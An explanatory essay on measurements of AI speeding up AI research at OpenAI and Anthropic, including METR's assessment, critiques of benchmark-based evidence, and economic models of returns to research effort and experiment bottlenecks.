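Making the routine 23% faster cut its running time by 19%. Because this reduced total training time by only 1%, the routine must have accounted for about a twentieth of the total, and even an instant version would have saved only about 5%. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% saving every three months, halving training time would take 69 savings, or about 17 years. The DeepMind team described the gains from this feedback loop as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

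### What enters the loop

None of the loops at AI companies is closed, since they constantly receive new inputs, the largest of which is computation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In June the agents' total had only just overtaken the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices.

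Experiments are another input. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company notes that its computing power had also grown. Unlike a chemistry experiment, an experiment in AI research is itself a computation. The code, the training data and the random numbers determine the result of a training run, much as the rules of chess determine the value of a position. Nobody can predict the result without doing the run, but the run adds no new observation of the physical world. AI research is therefore more like AlphaZero's training than a drug company's research, except when researchers are studying how people respond to a model.

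Benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models, also come from outside, and people or programs have to build them. New data and new staff come from outside too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's recent speed-up.

People also decide what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their own idea worked well only after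 Codex suggested a modification. The researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. As the September report describes, an AI classifier goes through records of the agents' work, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded.

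| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates count only tasks that agents completed unaided, and they vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but at 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

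OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learn which requests agents handle well and send more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The rate could also fall as agents improve, since people may give better agents harder work.

Completing more tasks does not necessarily make models improve faster. To measure the pace of improvement, OpenAI uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times Epoch's, or about 14 months of progress in 12. Agents' working time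 per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, so most of that growth came too late to show up in this trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training records, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

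Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

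That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

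The later rise may look steeper because of a slow start. Epoch AI finds that the leading models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period, so some of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with a change that had already sped up the field. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

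METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added roughly 80% of the old rate and everything else 20%.

Staff impressions point the same way but are much harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. A follow-up with better tools had a different problem, because the developers and tasks that probably benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment (METR,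 2026). In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, the increase implies that researchers' output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. The answer depends on how much of research is coding. In a standard economic model, if coding accounts for a third of the value of the work, output grows with the cube root of the quantity of code, so eight times as much code doubles output.

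### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and safer. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

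In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

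Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to recognise "dramatic acceleration" when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed this line. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said only that it might do so imminently. Estimates of the factor run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public data don't show whether it is above or below two.

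### Critics of the measurements

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the benchmarks behind these figures consist of tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, so rising scores show that the training works, but not that models are getting better at everything else AI research requires. He compares a fully enclosed self-improving system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that such a system would need varied input from outside.

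The comparison fits the self-judged loops that collapse, but not the companies' loops, which get computation, experiments, staff and tests from outside. His point about benchmarks is stronger, and METR largely agrees with it. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it may be overestimating, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle the question, and they didn't start over when an approach had plainly failed. OpenAI's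 researchers similarly say their agents lack "research taste", but one of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with what happens inside companies. Several well-known forecasts extend a METR chart of the longest benchmark tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Naam finds that on OpenAI's real work, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Real tasks often lack the clear instructions and definite end of benchmark tasks. The comparison covers only a few months and includes little Anthropic data, because Anthropic has released less.

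Some forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, Kwa published a forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, based on a simple model with eight parameters.

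### The returns parameter

The models behind such forecasts treat research as a production process that turns effort and computation into better software. They have no term for the information in a dataset. Software efficiency measures how much a developer gets from a given amount of hardware, so it doubles when the developer can train an equally good model with half the computation.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, centered their 2025 analysis of the question on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the effort anyone has put in so far). If cumulative effort doubles three times while efficiency doubles four times, r is 4/3, or about 1.3.

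Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1, cumulative effort has to double. This takes twice as much new effort as last time, and twice as many researchers supply it in the same time, so progress continues at a steady rate. If r is 2, cumulative effort needs to grow by only 41%, and the larger workforce gets there sooner. If r is one half, it has to quadruple, and the larger workforce falls behind. In general:

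time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

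Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. In every row, each generation of AI improves on the last, so self-improvement occurs even when r is 0.5. The value of r determines whether it speeds up or slows down. When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so something outside the formula must eventually slow the process.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in effort. A group at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and above 1 for some other kinds of software. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden put r for AI between 0.4 and 3.6, a range that covers every row of the table, with a central estimate of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress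 into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The calculation above counts only the researchers' thinking, but AI research also needs experiments, and fixed hardware can run only a limited number of them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI made this objection in 2025. If more thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting for results.

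How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computation contribute equally today, and thinking then becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of two-thirds, research can go at most four times as fast as before. With an elasticity of 0.9, the limit is 512 times, and above 1 there is no limit.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from the spending and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used total research computation, the elasticity was 2.58, so extra researchers could easily replace computation. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computation. They had too little data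 to tell which estimate is right. Researchers and computation also grew together, so the data are weak evidence of what happens when only one of them grows.

Davidson replied that plentiful AI researchers would use computation better. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and catch errors before a run starts. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. This efficiency helps less if the important experiments must be as large as the newest models, because those models keep growing.

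Current evidence suggests that both labour and computation matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes a researcher at Anthropic who used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more ideas, so more abundant labour does lead to more experiments. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering has sped up 1.6-fold and that this speeds up overall progress only about 1.15-fold, which is what the standard model gives if engineering contributes about 30% of the value. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was either 40% of their team's people or only 30% of its computation.

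METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned new details, and it isn't confident in its current one. The finding also doesn't measure r, because r assumes fixed hardware and the companies keep adding chips.

### What a ceiling would change

In these models, a ceiling on inputs would appear as a limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden place that limit between a million and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first AI that can do all the research. The limit would affect progress long before software reached it. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero at the limit, dropping by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to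 the limit, counted in factors of ten. That is a tenfold gain if the limit is a million times the starting efficiency, and a gain of about 460 times if it is 10¹⁶ times.

Measurements can't yet detect a ceiling of this kind. After one doubling of efficiency, a ceiling a million-fold away would have lowered r from 1.2 to 1.14, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about r. None of the companies holds its inputs fixed, so neither fast progress nor a slowdown in their data can test the claim that a fixed input has a limit.

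A limit set by experiments is easier to test. A company could give some teams much more agent time while holding their computation constant, and see whether they find improvements faster. If the teams with extra agents soon did no better than the others, the elasticity would be low and a rise in r from cleverer software would matter little. No company has published such a comparison. OpenAI came close to running one by accident in August 2026, when it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers moved much of the freed computation to other models, so the total computation used in the affected work hardly changed.

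Researchers could also test whether improvement is confined to tasks that a program can grade by repeating the NeurIPS experiment with each new generation of models and comparing the grades with the benchmark index. If the index kept rising while the agents still chose poor hypotheses, people would still have to supply the research directions, and the pace of progress would depend on how quickly they could supply them.
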